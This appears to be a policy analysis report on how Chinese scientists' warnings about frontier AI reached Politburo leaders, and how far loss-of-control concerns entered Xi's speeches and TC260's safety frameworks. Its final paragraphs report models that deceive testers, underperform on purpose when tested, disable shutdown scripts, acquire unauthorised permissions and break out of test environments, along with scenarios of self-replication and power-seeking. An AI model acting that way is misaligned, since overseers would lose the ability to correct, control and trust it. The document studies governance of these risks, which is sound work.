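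Lecturers have less freedom than this arrangement suggests. The party's Central Policy Research Office chooses the topic, apparently with the general secretary's final approval. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu, 2007) describes how lectures were prepared under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. Ministries assembled a research team and picked the speakers, subject to approval by the party's General Office. The team had about three months to write the text, and sometimes several teams competed for the job. Two central party offices checked the final version. Officials also attended two or three full rehearsals and corrected the lecturers' volume, tone and pace.

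If the party still works this way, several officials read a lecture on AI before the Politburo hears it, so an expert cannot easily slip in an unwelcome warning. A warning that did reach the Politburo would already have convinced some party staff that the leaders ought to hear it.

Lecturers have occasionally believed they changed policy. Zhang Li, who ran a research centre under the education ministry, spoke to the Politburo in 2006 and recalled a heated discussion of poverty in rural schools. The government later increased subsidies for poor rural students, and Zhang thought the lecture had helped. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of foreign affairs, spent four months preparing a 45-minute talk in 2004. Hu asked him about financial security and continued the conversation with him alone afterwards.

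These are the lecturers' own recollections, and both date from before Xi took power. Scholars gave every lecture in Hu's first term, but in Xi's first term the lecturers included 35 officials, executives and other non-scholars, and some sessions had no lecturer at all. Gore concluded that the sessions were becoming more a way for Xi to signal policy than an occasion for learning. Even in Hu's time, General Office staff told reporters that the sessions did more to get decisions carried out than to improve them. Lu judged that any effect on policy was indirect, slow and hard to measure.

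The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, each with a lecture by a professor. Gao Wen spoke at the first, on 31 October 2018. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Gao explained the subject and offered "his opinions and suggestions", which Xinhua did not describe (translated in DigiChina's *Translation: Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI*, 2018). Xi's speech afterwards was mostly about mastering core technologies and using them in industry and public services, with a short passage on preventing potential risks. Gao's paper on the dangers of human-level AI came out three years later, and nothing connects his lecture with that subject.

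The Politburo held its second session on AI more than six years after the first. Chinese and Western scientists issued their joint warnings, from the one-sentence statement on extinction risk to the Venice statement, between the two sessions, so none led promptly to a Politburo lecture on AI.

On 25 April 2025, Zheng Nanning gave the second lecture, on the development and supervision of AI. He is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University and directs a national laboratory that studies how to combine human and machine intelligence. The content of his briefing is not public. CSET's translated readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), records only that he lectured and "put forth suggestions for work". The phrase is routine, since experts at these sessions often offer "work recommendations", according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American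 research institute.

Three months later, at WAIC in July 2025, Zheng spoke publicly about loss of control. He argued that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies and countries rushing to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight. Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition: World AI Conference Recap* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

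Zheng may have given the Politburo the same warning about self-improving machines in April. He had presumably spent months preparing a lecture on supervising AI, and he probably did not form his view on such machines overnight. But the warning took up one slide of his WAIC talk. Most of the talk was about how AI had developed and where it would go next, and *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025), an article in a Chinese electronics newspaper, reported that part. He could have given the Politburo a similar talk without that slide, or he could have become more worried after April.

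Xi called for systems to monitor AI risks in his speech at the session, but he may not have been responding to the lecture. Gore found that Xi uses study sessions to promote policies he already favours.

Zheng signed none of the four IDAIS statements of 2023–2025, so his warning at WAIC suggests that worry about loss of control had spread beyond the small group who kept signing them. In September 2024, Matt Sheehan thought Andrew Yao might well be presenting to leaders at the level of the Politburo. The Politburo chose a different lecturer when it next studied AI, which is less encouraging for the group of signatories.

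Chinese legislators also hear expert lectures, and the texts of some are public. Tan Tieniu, a specialist in computer vision, lectured to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in 2018. DigiChina published a translation as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Sun Ninghui, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, addressed the same committee on 26 April 2024. Lectures on AI for lawmakers are fairly rare, according to Geopolitechs.

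Sun spoke six weeks after the Beijing dialogue produced its red lines, but his main concerns were developing the real economy and overcoming American technology restrictions, according to The Diplomat's *Chinese Leadership's In-House Lecture Offers Valuable Insights into China's AI Strategy* (2024). In a passage reproduced by Backer (2024), in *Shaping Algorithmic Governance in an Era of "High Quality Development"*, Sun contrasted an America that prefers the high returns of the virtual economy with a China that also builds electric cars, batteries and high-speed railways. His lecture shows that a leading computer scientist with an hour of the leadership's attention could reasonably spend most of it on industry, though a lecture to legislators is a poor guide to what Zheng told the Politburo a year later.

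### Xi's letter and the private meetings

Of the well-known signatories, Yao has the closest publicly documented personal connection to Xi. Xi sent him a letter on 11 June 2024, three weeks after *Science* published the paper on extreme risks that Yao co-wrote. Some accounts of Chinese AI safety cite the letter as a sign of Yao's influence, which is fair if they mean his status.

Xi's letter was a reply to one in which Yao described his twenty years of teaching and research in China and his commitment to the country's "great rejuvenation", according to Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024). The full Chinese text, Xi (2024), *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智的回信*, is very short. Xi praised Yao's patriotism and hard work, and hoped that he would go on training talented people and help China become self-reliant in science and technology. He did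 not mention AI safety or AI in general. Yao told a reporter that he felt "greatly inspired" and would keep nurturing top talent, as Zhao (2024) reported in *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*.

The letter may still have helped Yao indirectly, since a scientist whom Xi has just praised can probably say alarming things in public with less fear of the consequences. The next month, at a WAIC that Premier Li Qiang attended, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans and said "we are going to be eliminated" if people did nothing.

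In an interview published as Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan called Yao one of the computer scientists the government listens to most. But he said that outsiders had to infer whether Yao's warnings reached the higher levels of government, and that the evidence was circumstantial.

The Beijing dialogue of March 2024 is the clearest recorded case of the scientists putting their specific proposals to people in government. On its second day, they met senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented their red lines and discussed existential risk, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement.

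The account comes from the organisers, who had an interest in presenting the meeting as a success. They did not name the officials, their ministries or their ranks, so it is unclear whether the officials had any power over AI rules. The officials' enthusiasm may also have been politeness towards a group of eminent scientists. At minimum, some senior officials had heard the red lines in person by March 2024, four months before the party's Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety.

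On 24 July 2025, during the fourth dialogue in Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, which had heard Zheng's lecture in April. According to Concordia AI, Yao also attended, along with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft.

The Shanghai Municipal Government's English account, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), names only Hinton among the visitors. It reports that Chen wanted to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction" and that the guests praised the city's progress. Concordia AI quotes a somewhat fuller version, in which the foreign guests said AI's opportunities came with challenges and progress "must be balanced with safety".

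Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology, during WAIC. At that meeting he said that AI posed several safety risks and "must remain under human control". Neither official account of the meetings specifies which risks were discussed. Hinton's public speeches that week were largely about loss of control, and Concordia AI thinks it likely that he raised the same subject in private. The officials' decision to meet him suggests that they were willing to hear about it, but any city leader promoting a major AI conference would want to meet a Nobel laureate on what seems to have been his first trip to China.

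Scientists worried about frontier AI were also competing for Chinese leaders' attention with people who had other priorities. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which showed that China could build models to rival America's. Within weeks, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li and Xi. There is no record of a comparable meeting about AI risk between Xi and any of the five best-known signatories.

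### Unofficial dialogues with foreigners

IDAIS is one of several forums where Chinese and foreign experts discuss AI without officially representing their governments. Diplomats call these "track 2" dialogues, as opposed to "track 1" talks between governments. Participants can try out ideas that their governments are not ready to propose, then tell officials at home what the other side seems willing to accept. Retired officials are particularly useful because they know what their former colleagues want to find out.

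Fu Ying heads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. As a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, she probably has easier access to the foreign ministry than any of the computer scientists do. Her background also helps explain why she signed three IDAIS statements despite having no technical record in AI. She was already interested in the subject by 2019, when she led the development of principles under which AI should be safe or secure, and controllable.

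In July 2025 her centre and Xue's institute at Tsinghua joined Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups in hosting a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule encourages candour, but it also means that a Chinese participant could brief a ministry the following week without leaving a public trace.

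The evidence is weakest on whether participants reported back to the government, and on what they said. A published joint statement can serve as a report, since any official can read it, and Tsinghua has publicised several in Chinese. At the Beijing dialogue, officials joined the scientists on the second day. For most other meetings, outsiders know who hosted the talks and what they were about, but can only assume that someone passed the results on. That assumption is reasonable, given how closely these institutes work with the government, but outsiders still don't know whether participants passed on the warnings about AI or mainly their impressions of the Americans.

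### State laboratories and ministry think tanks

Some experts hardly need a route to officials because they work for government-backed institutions. Sheehan named two heads of state-sponsored laboratories, Zhang HongJiang of BAAI and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, when discussing whom the leadership might be listening to. He also said that professors at Peking and Tsinghua universities had "definitely been consulted" on China's AI regulations, though he did not name them or say what they advised.

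BAAI was the Chinese partner for the Beijing dialogue and probably helped bring the officials there, because a foreign non-profit would have struggled to assemble them by itself.

The evidence in Zhou's case is rarer, because an official cited his idea in public. At WAIC in July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation under the NDRC, the state economic planner, praised Zhou's "45-degree law" as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety. The idea was easy for a planner to like because it does not require any developer to slow down.

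CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is closer still to the people who write rules, because its staff do much of the ministry's technical work. At the same WAIC session, its head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CCID, another research body under the ministry, also provides research and technical services to the government, but has little record of work on AI risk.

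Chinese leaders have long relied on experts from inside government. Lu counted 87 experts who lectured to the Politburo between 2002 and 2007. More than half came from government research institutes and only 29 from universities, including three from Tsinghua. These figures are old and cover every field of policy, and both of the Politburo's AI lecturers came from universities. Still, the figures are a reason to take a relatively unknown CAICT researcher as seriously as a famous signatory. The researcher's influence would be harder to see, because staff of a ministry think tank write memos that the public never reads.

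The table separates the evidence that each contact took place from the evidence that frontier risk came up.

| Person | Route | Date | Evidence of contact | Evidence that frontier risk came up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Chair of the science ministry's AI governance committee | 2021 | Strong | Moderate: the committee's norms demanded human control of AI |
| Xue Lan | External adviser to the State Council | By 2025 | Moderate: no formal post named | None public |
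| Zeng Yi | Member of the same governance committee | 2023–2025 | Strong | None public for the committee's work in these years |
| Zeng Yi | UN Security Council briefing | 2023 | Strong, but Chinese diplomats were only part of the audience | Strong: he warned of extinction |
| Gao Wen | Strategic advisory committee and Politburo lecture | 2018 | Strong | None public |
| Zheng Nanning | Politburo lecture | April 2025 | Strong | Weak: he warned of loss of control in public three months later |
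| IDAIS scientists | Meeting with senior officials in Beijing | March 2024 | Moderate: organisers' account, officials unnamed | Moderate: same account |
| Andrew Yao | Exchange of letters with Xi | June 2024 | Strong | None: Xi wrote about talent and self-reliance |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao | Meeting with Chen Jining | July 2025 | Strong for Hinton, moderate for Yao | Weak: safety in general terms |
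| Geoffrey Hinton | Meeting with Long Teng | July 2025 | Strong | Moderate: he spoke of keeping AI under human control |
| Fu Ying | Talks with American think tanks | Before and during 2023–2025 | Strong for the talks, weak for reports to officials | Weak |
| Zhou Bowen | Head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | July 2025 | Moderate: an NDRC official praised his rule | Moderate: the official linked the rule to frontier safety |

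## What have party leaders said about AI safety since 2024?

Between January 2024 and July 2026, Chinese leaders went from giving general assurances that humans must control AI to Xi Jinping publicly calling for measures against loss of control. The change was less steady than it looks when the quotations are read in order, because the party's most authoritative texts were also among its vaguest. Until 2026, the most memorable warnings came in speeches to foreigners.

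These statements differ in authority and specificity. Central Committee decisions carry the most authority, followed by Xi's speeches and then those of the premier and vice-premiers. Specificity depends on how clearly the text names a frontier risk. A call for "AI safety" is the least specific because *anquan* has such a broad meaning. A demand for human control is more specific, and a reference to loss of control or AI-assisted weapons is more specific still.

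### The clause in the Third Plenum decision

The Central Committee adopted its reform programme on 18 July 2024 at the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the party's domestic agenda roughly once every five years. The official English version, *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), has 60 numbered items and a 2029 deadline for completing the reforms. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise found four mentions of AI in the resolution. Only one is about safety, and it takes up half a sentence. The other three concern strategic industries, the management of generative AI, and cooperation with countries in China's Belt and Road programme.

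In the official English translation, the party will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The Chinese is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, literally "establish an AI safety/security supervision system", which could mean protecting people from AI, protecting AI systems from attackers, or both. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, notes that the party's translators chose "safety", although translators of some earlier documents had used "security". The party's translators knew the difference, because they wrote "biosafety and biosecurity" in the preceding sentence. However, "oversight" is slightly weaker than *jianguan* (监管), which covers both supervision and regulation.

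The clause's position is more informative than its wording. It appears in the chapter on national security, in item 51 on public security, alongside disaster relief, workplace accidents, food, drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. Generative AI appears in the chapter on culture, in item 40, which covers governing cyberspace and managing online opinion. The drafters therefore placed AI safety apart from concerns about what chatbots tell people.

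This is good evidence that the clause concerns more than censorship, but it does not show that the drafters were thinking about loss of control. Food inspectors deal with frequent and mostly limited harms, while biosafety officials also prepare for rare disasters, and an AI regulator could resemble either. The other half of the sentence is about cybersecurity, which is handled by the CAC, an agency focused on content.

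Matt Sheehan, quoted in Bit Wise, called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that concerns about AI safety had reached the top leadership and that the leaders intended to act. The China Media Project, which traced the idea of such a system to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, also thought AI safety had moved rapidly up the party's agenda. Both readings are reasonable, since even a half-sentence in a Central Committee decision obliges officials to do something. Concordia AI was certain that they would implement it. But the clause doesn't specify a ministry, a law or a type of AI, so officials could meet the obligation in very different ways.

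### How the party explained the clause

Party members received an official explanation in *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Study Press, which belongs to the party's Propaganda Department, compiled the book with a publisher under the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Question 97 is why China needs a regulatory system for AI *anquan*, a word that can mean either safety or security. The English translation from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, uses "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in the answer.

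The compilers say that AI may change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, infringe personal privacy, and challenge the norms of international relations. Most of these problems could result from AI that works as its developers intended. The answer does not mention loss of control, biological weapons or models that deceive their operators.

Its argument about timing is closer to that of the scientists who signed the joint statements. The compilers call for learning from past cases of "development first, governance later" and for giving up growth that comes at the expense of safety. They describe AI's risks as hard to predict and want regulators to examine each disruptive innovation for loopholes and blind spots. Someone worried about frontier AI could cite this to justify testing models before release, though the compilers do not propose such tests.

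Another reason the compilers wanted a domestic regulatory system for AI was to strengthen China's position abroad. They note that the United States has written AI safety standards, the European Union has made rules, and Britain has hosted the first AI safety summit, and they want China to help lead global governance. In the same passage, they oppose American-style technology restrictions, which Chinese officials call a "small yard with a high fence".

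A less authoritative source gave a more alarming interpretation. In December 2024, an office head at the China Institutes for Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, published an essay on AI and national security. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the essay acknowledges that scientific innovation could trigger a catastrophe and recommends preventing the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. It predicts that the Third Plenum decision will make AI safety a key area of work for five years.

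Even this essay does not explicitly describe a scenario in which people lose control of AI. It lists falling behind other countries in AI as a national security risk, alongside cyberattacks and deepfakes. An official who accepted the whole list would have reason both to regulate AI more tightly and to develop it faster.

### Speeches to foreign audiences

Premier Li Qiang had already been more specific than the Third Plenum decision when he described human control over AI as a red line at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. He spoke two months before the Beijing dialogue, so he was not drawing on its five red lines. Chinese officials use the term for many kinds of limits. The Third Plenum decision, for example, sets red lines for ecological conservation but none for AI.

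Li also spoke at WAIC in Shanghai in July 2024, shortly before the plenum, and argued for better AI governance. At a round table there, ministers and other delegates from more than 30 countries discussed safety "bottom lines". The conference's Shanghai Declaration called for preventing AI's misuse by terrorists and its use in hacking. It was clearer about misuse than anything the Central Committee approved that month, but it was an international statement with no force inside China.

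Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, gave the most quoted speech of the period at Davos on 21 January 2025. He sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, so he has more direct responsibility for AI than most leaders who discuss it. He compared safety measures to a car's brakes, saying that a driver who cannot trust them "can't step on the accelerator with confidence". He also praised the United Nations' work on nuclear and biological dangers and wanted it to have a central role in AI.

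Ding then called disorderly competition between countries over AI a "gray rhino", which means a probable and serious danger that people neglect. Concordia AI points out that top officials rarely apply the term to particular risks, and that when they did so in finance, the government tended to take concrete action afterward. But Ding did not apply the term to an AI system that escapes human control. He added that China would not engage in "reckless international competition", which was also a criticism of American policy.

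Ding's brake metaphor is also easy to over-interpret. He rejected the idea that safety and development conflict, and his brakes were meant to let the driver go faster. The Beijing and Venice signatories demanded proof of safety from developers, which would sometimes mean stopping development. Ding gave no sign of accepting such a stop.

In February 2025, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, a Politburo member, attended the AI Action Summit in Paris as Xi's special representative. China had sent only a vice-minister to the Bletchley summit in 2023. Zhang spoke of promoting development while safeguarding AI security. China signed the final statement, while the United States and Britain declined to. The statement was mostly about development, and the summit produced no concrete safety protocols and placed fewer demands on developers than Bletchley had.

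The leaders said much less at the annual session of the legislature in March 2025. The Government Work Report, which sets out the government's priorities for the year, had new references to large models and "embodied AI", such as robots, but didn't mention AI safety. A senior member of its drafting team raised the subject at a press conference, saying that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety". For the first time, the separate report by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) called for integrating safety and ethics into AI research and use. Concordia AI was not surprised that safety received little attention, because the meeting focuses on the economy.

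That explanation is fair, but the contrast still matters because, in early 2025, the safety language was stronger where it required less of officials. A leader at Davos wants China to look responsible and can talk about safety without placing any burden on Chinese companies, while a target in the work report gives ministries work to do.

Li returned to WAIC in July 2025 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly headquartered in Shanghai (CGTN, *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance*, 2025). A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

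### What Xi told the Politburo in 2025

Chinese officials did include AI safety in domestic planning during the same months. On 25 February 2025, the government released a new National Emergency Response Plan to replace the 2005 version. The plan lists AI safety among the risks that officials must monitor, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and unusual financial events. Three days later, the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. It again grouped AI with disasters, industrial accidents, food, drugs and cybersecurity, and Xi favoured preventing harm in these fields.

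These two texts make it less likely that the Third Plenum clause was a one-off remark. Within eight months, the party leadership and the State Council had both treated AI as a possible source of public emergencies, though neither described what an AI emergency would look like.

The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025. In the official summary, which CSET translated, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". His tone was more urgent than at the first such session, in 2018, when he spoke of preventing potential risks. At the 2025 session, he also called for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

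In the last of these requests, Xi was treating AI the way China usually treats public hazards. The request attracted attention abroad because it sounds like preparation for a serious accident, but the Third Plenum decision has similar wording on disease and biosafety. It lists monitoring, early warning and emergency response for disease, and monitoring and early warning for biosafety. An agency built on that model could be very useful if a frontier system began to behave dangerously. Xi named no particular risk, though, so the agency could equally end up tracking fraud and data leaks.

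CSET's English version of the summary of Xi's remarks runs to about 580 words in six paragraphs. Only one paragraph, of about 75 words, or roughly an eighth of the total, deals with risk. Four paragraphs, making up three quarters of the text, are mostly about developing AI through better chips and software, new industries, more computing power, government support and education. The sixth is about international cooperation. The official topic was the "development and supervision" of AI, but supervision got far less space than development.

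| Subject of paragraph | Approximate words | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI's importance and China's overall approach | 125 | 21% |
| Research, chips and software | 90 | 16% |
| Industry, data and computing power | 105 | 18% |
| Policy support, education and talent | 115 | 20% |
| Risk, law and emergency response | 75 | 13% |
| International cooperation | 70 | 12% |

The summary also uses "controllable" in two senses. Xi wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and he wanted China's basic AI hardware and software to be "autonomously controllable" (自主可控), meaning that foreign governments cannot cut China off from the technology.

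### The five-year plan

In October 2025, the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations have about the same authority as the Third Plenum decision, and the plan that followed in 2026 was based on them. Xi told the committee that he had led the drafting group. His deputies included Li Qiang and Ding Xuexiang, the two leaders who had raised the dangers of AI at Davos.

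Even so, the recommendations are no more specific than the April summary. Their main passage on AI is about using it throughout the economy, followed by a call to strengthen AI governance through laws, policies, application rules and ethical standards, the same four instruments Xi listed in April. A separate passage on national security lists AI among many emerging fields, such as data, biology, space and the deep sea, in which China should build up its capacity. Neither passage mentions loss of control.

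Party plans of this kind set priorities for ministries and provincial governments. They have to cover everything from pensions to the armed forces, so they are unlikely to discuss a risk as specific as deceptive models. The recommendations give provincial officials much clearer instructions on spreading AI through the local economy than on preventing a catastrophe.

### Xi's remarks on loss of control in 2026

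On 30 January 2026, the Politburo held a study session on "future industries". Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, gave a lecture. He had warned of AI-assisted weapons six months earlier. The official summary, which CSIS translated as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), records only that Xi wanted to "guard against related risks".

About four months later, the party journal *Qiushi* published a fuller text of the speech, in which Xi named the risks as technology getting out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics, and the abuse of data. He also repeated his call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He told officials that they had to study new technologies properly and could not make decisions about them like blind men feeling an elephant.

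The fuller January text shows that an official summary can leave out the most specific thing Xi said about risk. The lack of any mention of loss of control in the summary of the April 2025 session is therefore only weak evidence that the subject did not come up. Xi may have raised it, but the January text does not prove that he did, and in January he was speaking about new technologies in general, not only AI.

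Xi became more openly worried that summer. In a speech to scientists on 8 July, he called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) described his change in tone as a shift from saying AI might go wrong to saying it is going wrong.

Nine days later, Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time and gave the keynote. He asked how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. He said that AI should be a trusted tool, that governments should prevent its abuse and malicious use, and that it must always remain under human control. He also called for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* contains the official Chinese and English texts side by side (Xi, 2026).

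The Chinese version of that last sentence links speed and safety more strongly: the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures that prevent loss of control (失控). The English has only "with AI advancing at a staggering speed". In another passage, the English makes safety sound more important than the Chinese does. Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and safety (发展和安全并重), but the English version has "great emphasis on safety and security".

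Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Her comment is in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists. Xi's language had become clearer, but the share of the text about safety or risk had hardly grown. It was about 14% of the English text (roughly 185 of 1,350 words), compared with 13% of the April 2025 summary.

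The table rates the main statements on both scales. None is as specific as the scientists' Beijing red lines of March 2024.

| Statement | Date | Authority | Specificity about frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang at Davos | January 2024 | Medium | Medium: human control as a red line |
| Third Plenum decision | July 2024 | Very high | Low: AI safety, with no danger named |
| Party study guide | 2024 | Medium | Low: jobs, ethics, privacy and international norms |
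| Ding Xuexiang at Davos | January 2025 | Medium | Low: the danger he named was disorderly competition |
| Politburo summary | April 2025 | High | Low: "unprecedented" but unnamed risks |
| Five-year plan recommendations | October 2025 | Very high | Low: AI governance and national security capacity |
| Xi to the Politburo, fuller text | January 2026 | High | Medium: loss of control of new technologies in general |
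| Xi at WAIC | July 2026 | High | Fairly high: loss of control of AI, malicious use, human control |

### What Xi may have meant

*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is an ordinary Chinese word that can also describe a skidding car, and it does not specify who loses control or how. When Zhang Bo spoke of lost control in 2022, he meant only that AI systems were unreliable and hard to explain. Xi may have been using the word in the same way to ask for more dependable products, or he may have been worried about systems that resist human correction, which is what Andrew Yao or Geoffrey Hinton would mean by it.

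Arcesati thought the word probably referred to AI systems misbehaving, but she was not convinced that Chinese leaders were worried about *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. She saw one hint of that worry in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), since inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. But TC260 had already used the Chinese word for "inherent" in its 2024 safety framework to cover problems such as unexplainable decisions and false answers, so Xi's phrase is weak evidence of concern about alignment.

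Arcesati also pointed to an essay that *Qiushi* published the same week, apparently Wen Ping's *Let Technology Always Be a Human Tool* (2026). It gave her the impression that the party was moving towards a broad idea of human control, which includes people keeping their own judgement and power in a world full of AI. A person who lets a chatbot make every decision has lost control in this sense, even if the chatbot does exactly what its developer wants. The *Science* paper on extreme risks described people gradually giving up control in a similar way, so the broad idea partly overlaps with the scientists' concerns.

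When Xi mentioned loss of control, he likely meant an AI system behaving in ways nobody wanted. Earlier in the same speech, he had asked for AI to be secure and warned against malicious use, so he had no need to add a further phrase if he meant only hacking or crime. He did not indicate in the speech how bad he thought the consequences could be.

Chinese officials did not treat loss of control as the speech's main message. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English summary, omits the sentence on loss of control but keeps Xi's demand for permanent human control. The ministry also cut most of the surrounding passage, and may have been saving space. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), an outside news report, also quoted the line about human control and gave more attention to China's offers to developing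 countries.

Xi had good diplomatic reasons to talk about safety that week. China and the United States were preparing for their first government talks on AI since Donald Trump returned to office, and China was launching its new cooperation organisation. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that leaders had usually mentioned safety at the end of their remarks on AI, and that Xi had given it more prominence. She linked this to the quality of Chinese models. She said the dangers of frontier AI had seemed distant to Chinese officials when the models were well behind, but now that they were close to the frontier, a government seeking to lead on AI had to engage with other countries' fears. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

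Diplomacy cannot fully explain these statements, because Xi had spoken to the Politburo behind closed doors about technology getting out of control in January, six months before the Shanghai speech. The Shanghai speech was more explicit, but the January one is better evidence of his private concerns because he had no foreign audience to impress.

Despite his worries, Xi encouraged open-source AI in the same WAIC speech, although the London signatories had asked for extra safeguards on open-weight models three months earlier. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took his remarks to mean that China was not yet ready to abandon open source, whatever its safety concerns. But she also expected the speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese developers may publish.

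## How far did frontier risk enter standards, law and company promises?

Since 2024, Chinese standards officials have described frontier risk in increasing detail, but almost always in non-binding documents. Binding rules still deal mainly with what AI systems tell the public. Leading developers have also made safety promises, which outsiders can rarely check.

### Three versions of a voluntary framework

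TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, released its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, less than two months after the Third Plenum decision. The framework lists AI risks and suggests remedies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described its treatment of frontier risks as substantial, although the framework's main passage on loss of control is one sentence long.

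The last risk listed in the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is that AI may one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The Chinese text is more tentative, stating only that this cannot be ruled out. Chinese and Western scientists had already addressed self-replication and power seeking in the first two red lines they agreed in Beijing that March.

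TC260 classed loss of control as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and changing attitudes to work and childbearing. For ethical risks, it recommended filtering training data, checking model outputs, and setting up emergency controls for AI in key sectors. Filtering might make a model less prejudiced, but it would do little to prevent loss of control, such as a model taking over other people's servers.

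The drafters were more practical about misuse. They warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive data from these fields out of training sets and to trace how customers use their systems. They also counted foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a safety risk, which shows how much *anquan* can cover even in a document about AI's dangers.

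Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. Its new scenario begins with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence, after which the system gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. TC260 also added a governing principle of trusted application and preventing loss of control. A commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

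*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identified several practical additions to the framework. A new appendix calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, and the framework suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. The drafters warned that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through systems that look up outside documents before answering. They also discussed the risks of open-weight models, in what Sheehan and Singer considered the first authoritative Chinese treatment of the subject, but proposed only better assessment to address flaws that spread from those models.

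TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre issued the framework under the CAC's guidance. The acknowledgements include influential technical bodies, research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Version 2.0 is therefore good evidence of what a wide circle of Chinese specialists could agree on, but weaker evidence of what ministers cared about, because it covers nearly thirty risks without clearly ranking them. Sheehan and Singer expected control of political content to remain the main concern.

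Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the shift towards keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in how officials think about governance. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, where much criticism was unlikely.

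Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. The CAC again guided its preparation by a group that included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own data and technology support centre, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The biggest change is that the framework no longer describes loss of control only as speculation about the future.

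TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists unexpected behaviour under model security, in its section on technical flaws. It warns that a model may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions in order to finish a task. The framework cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores.

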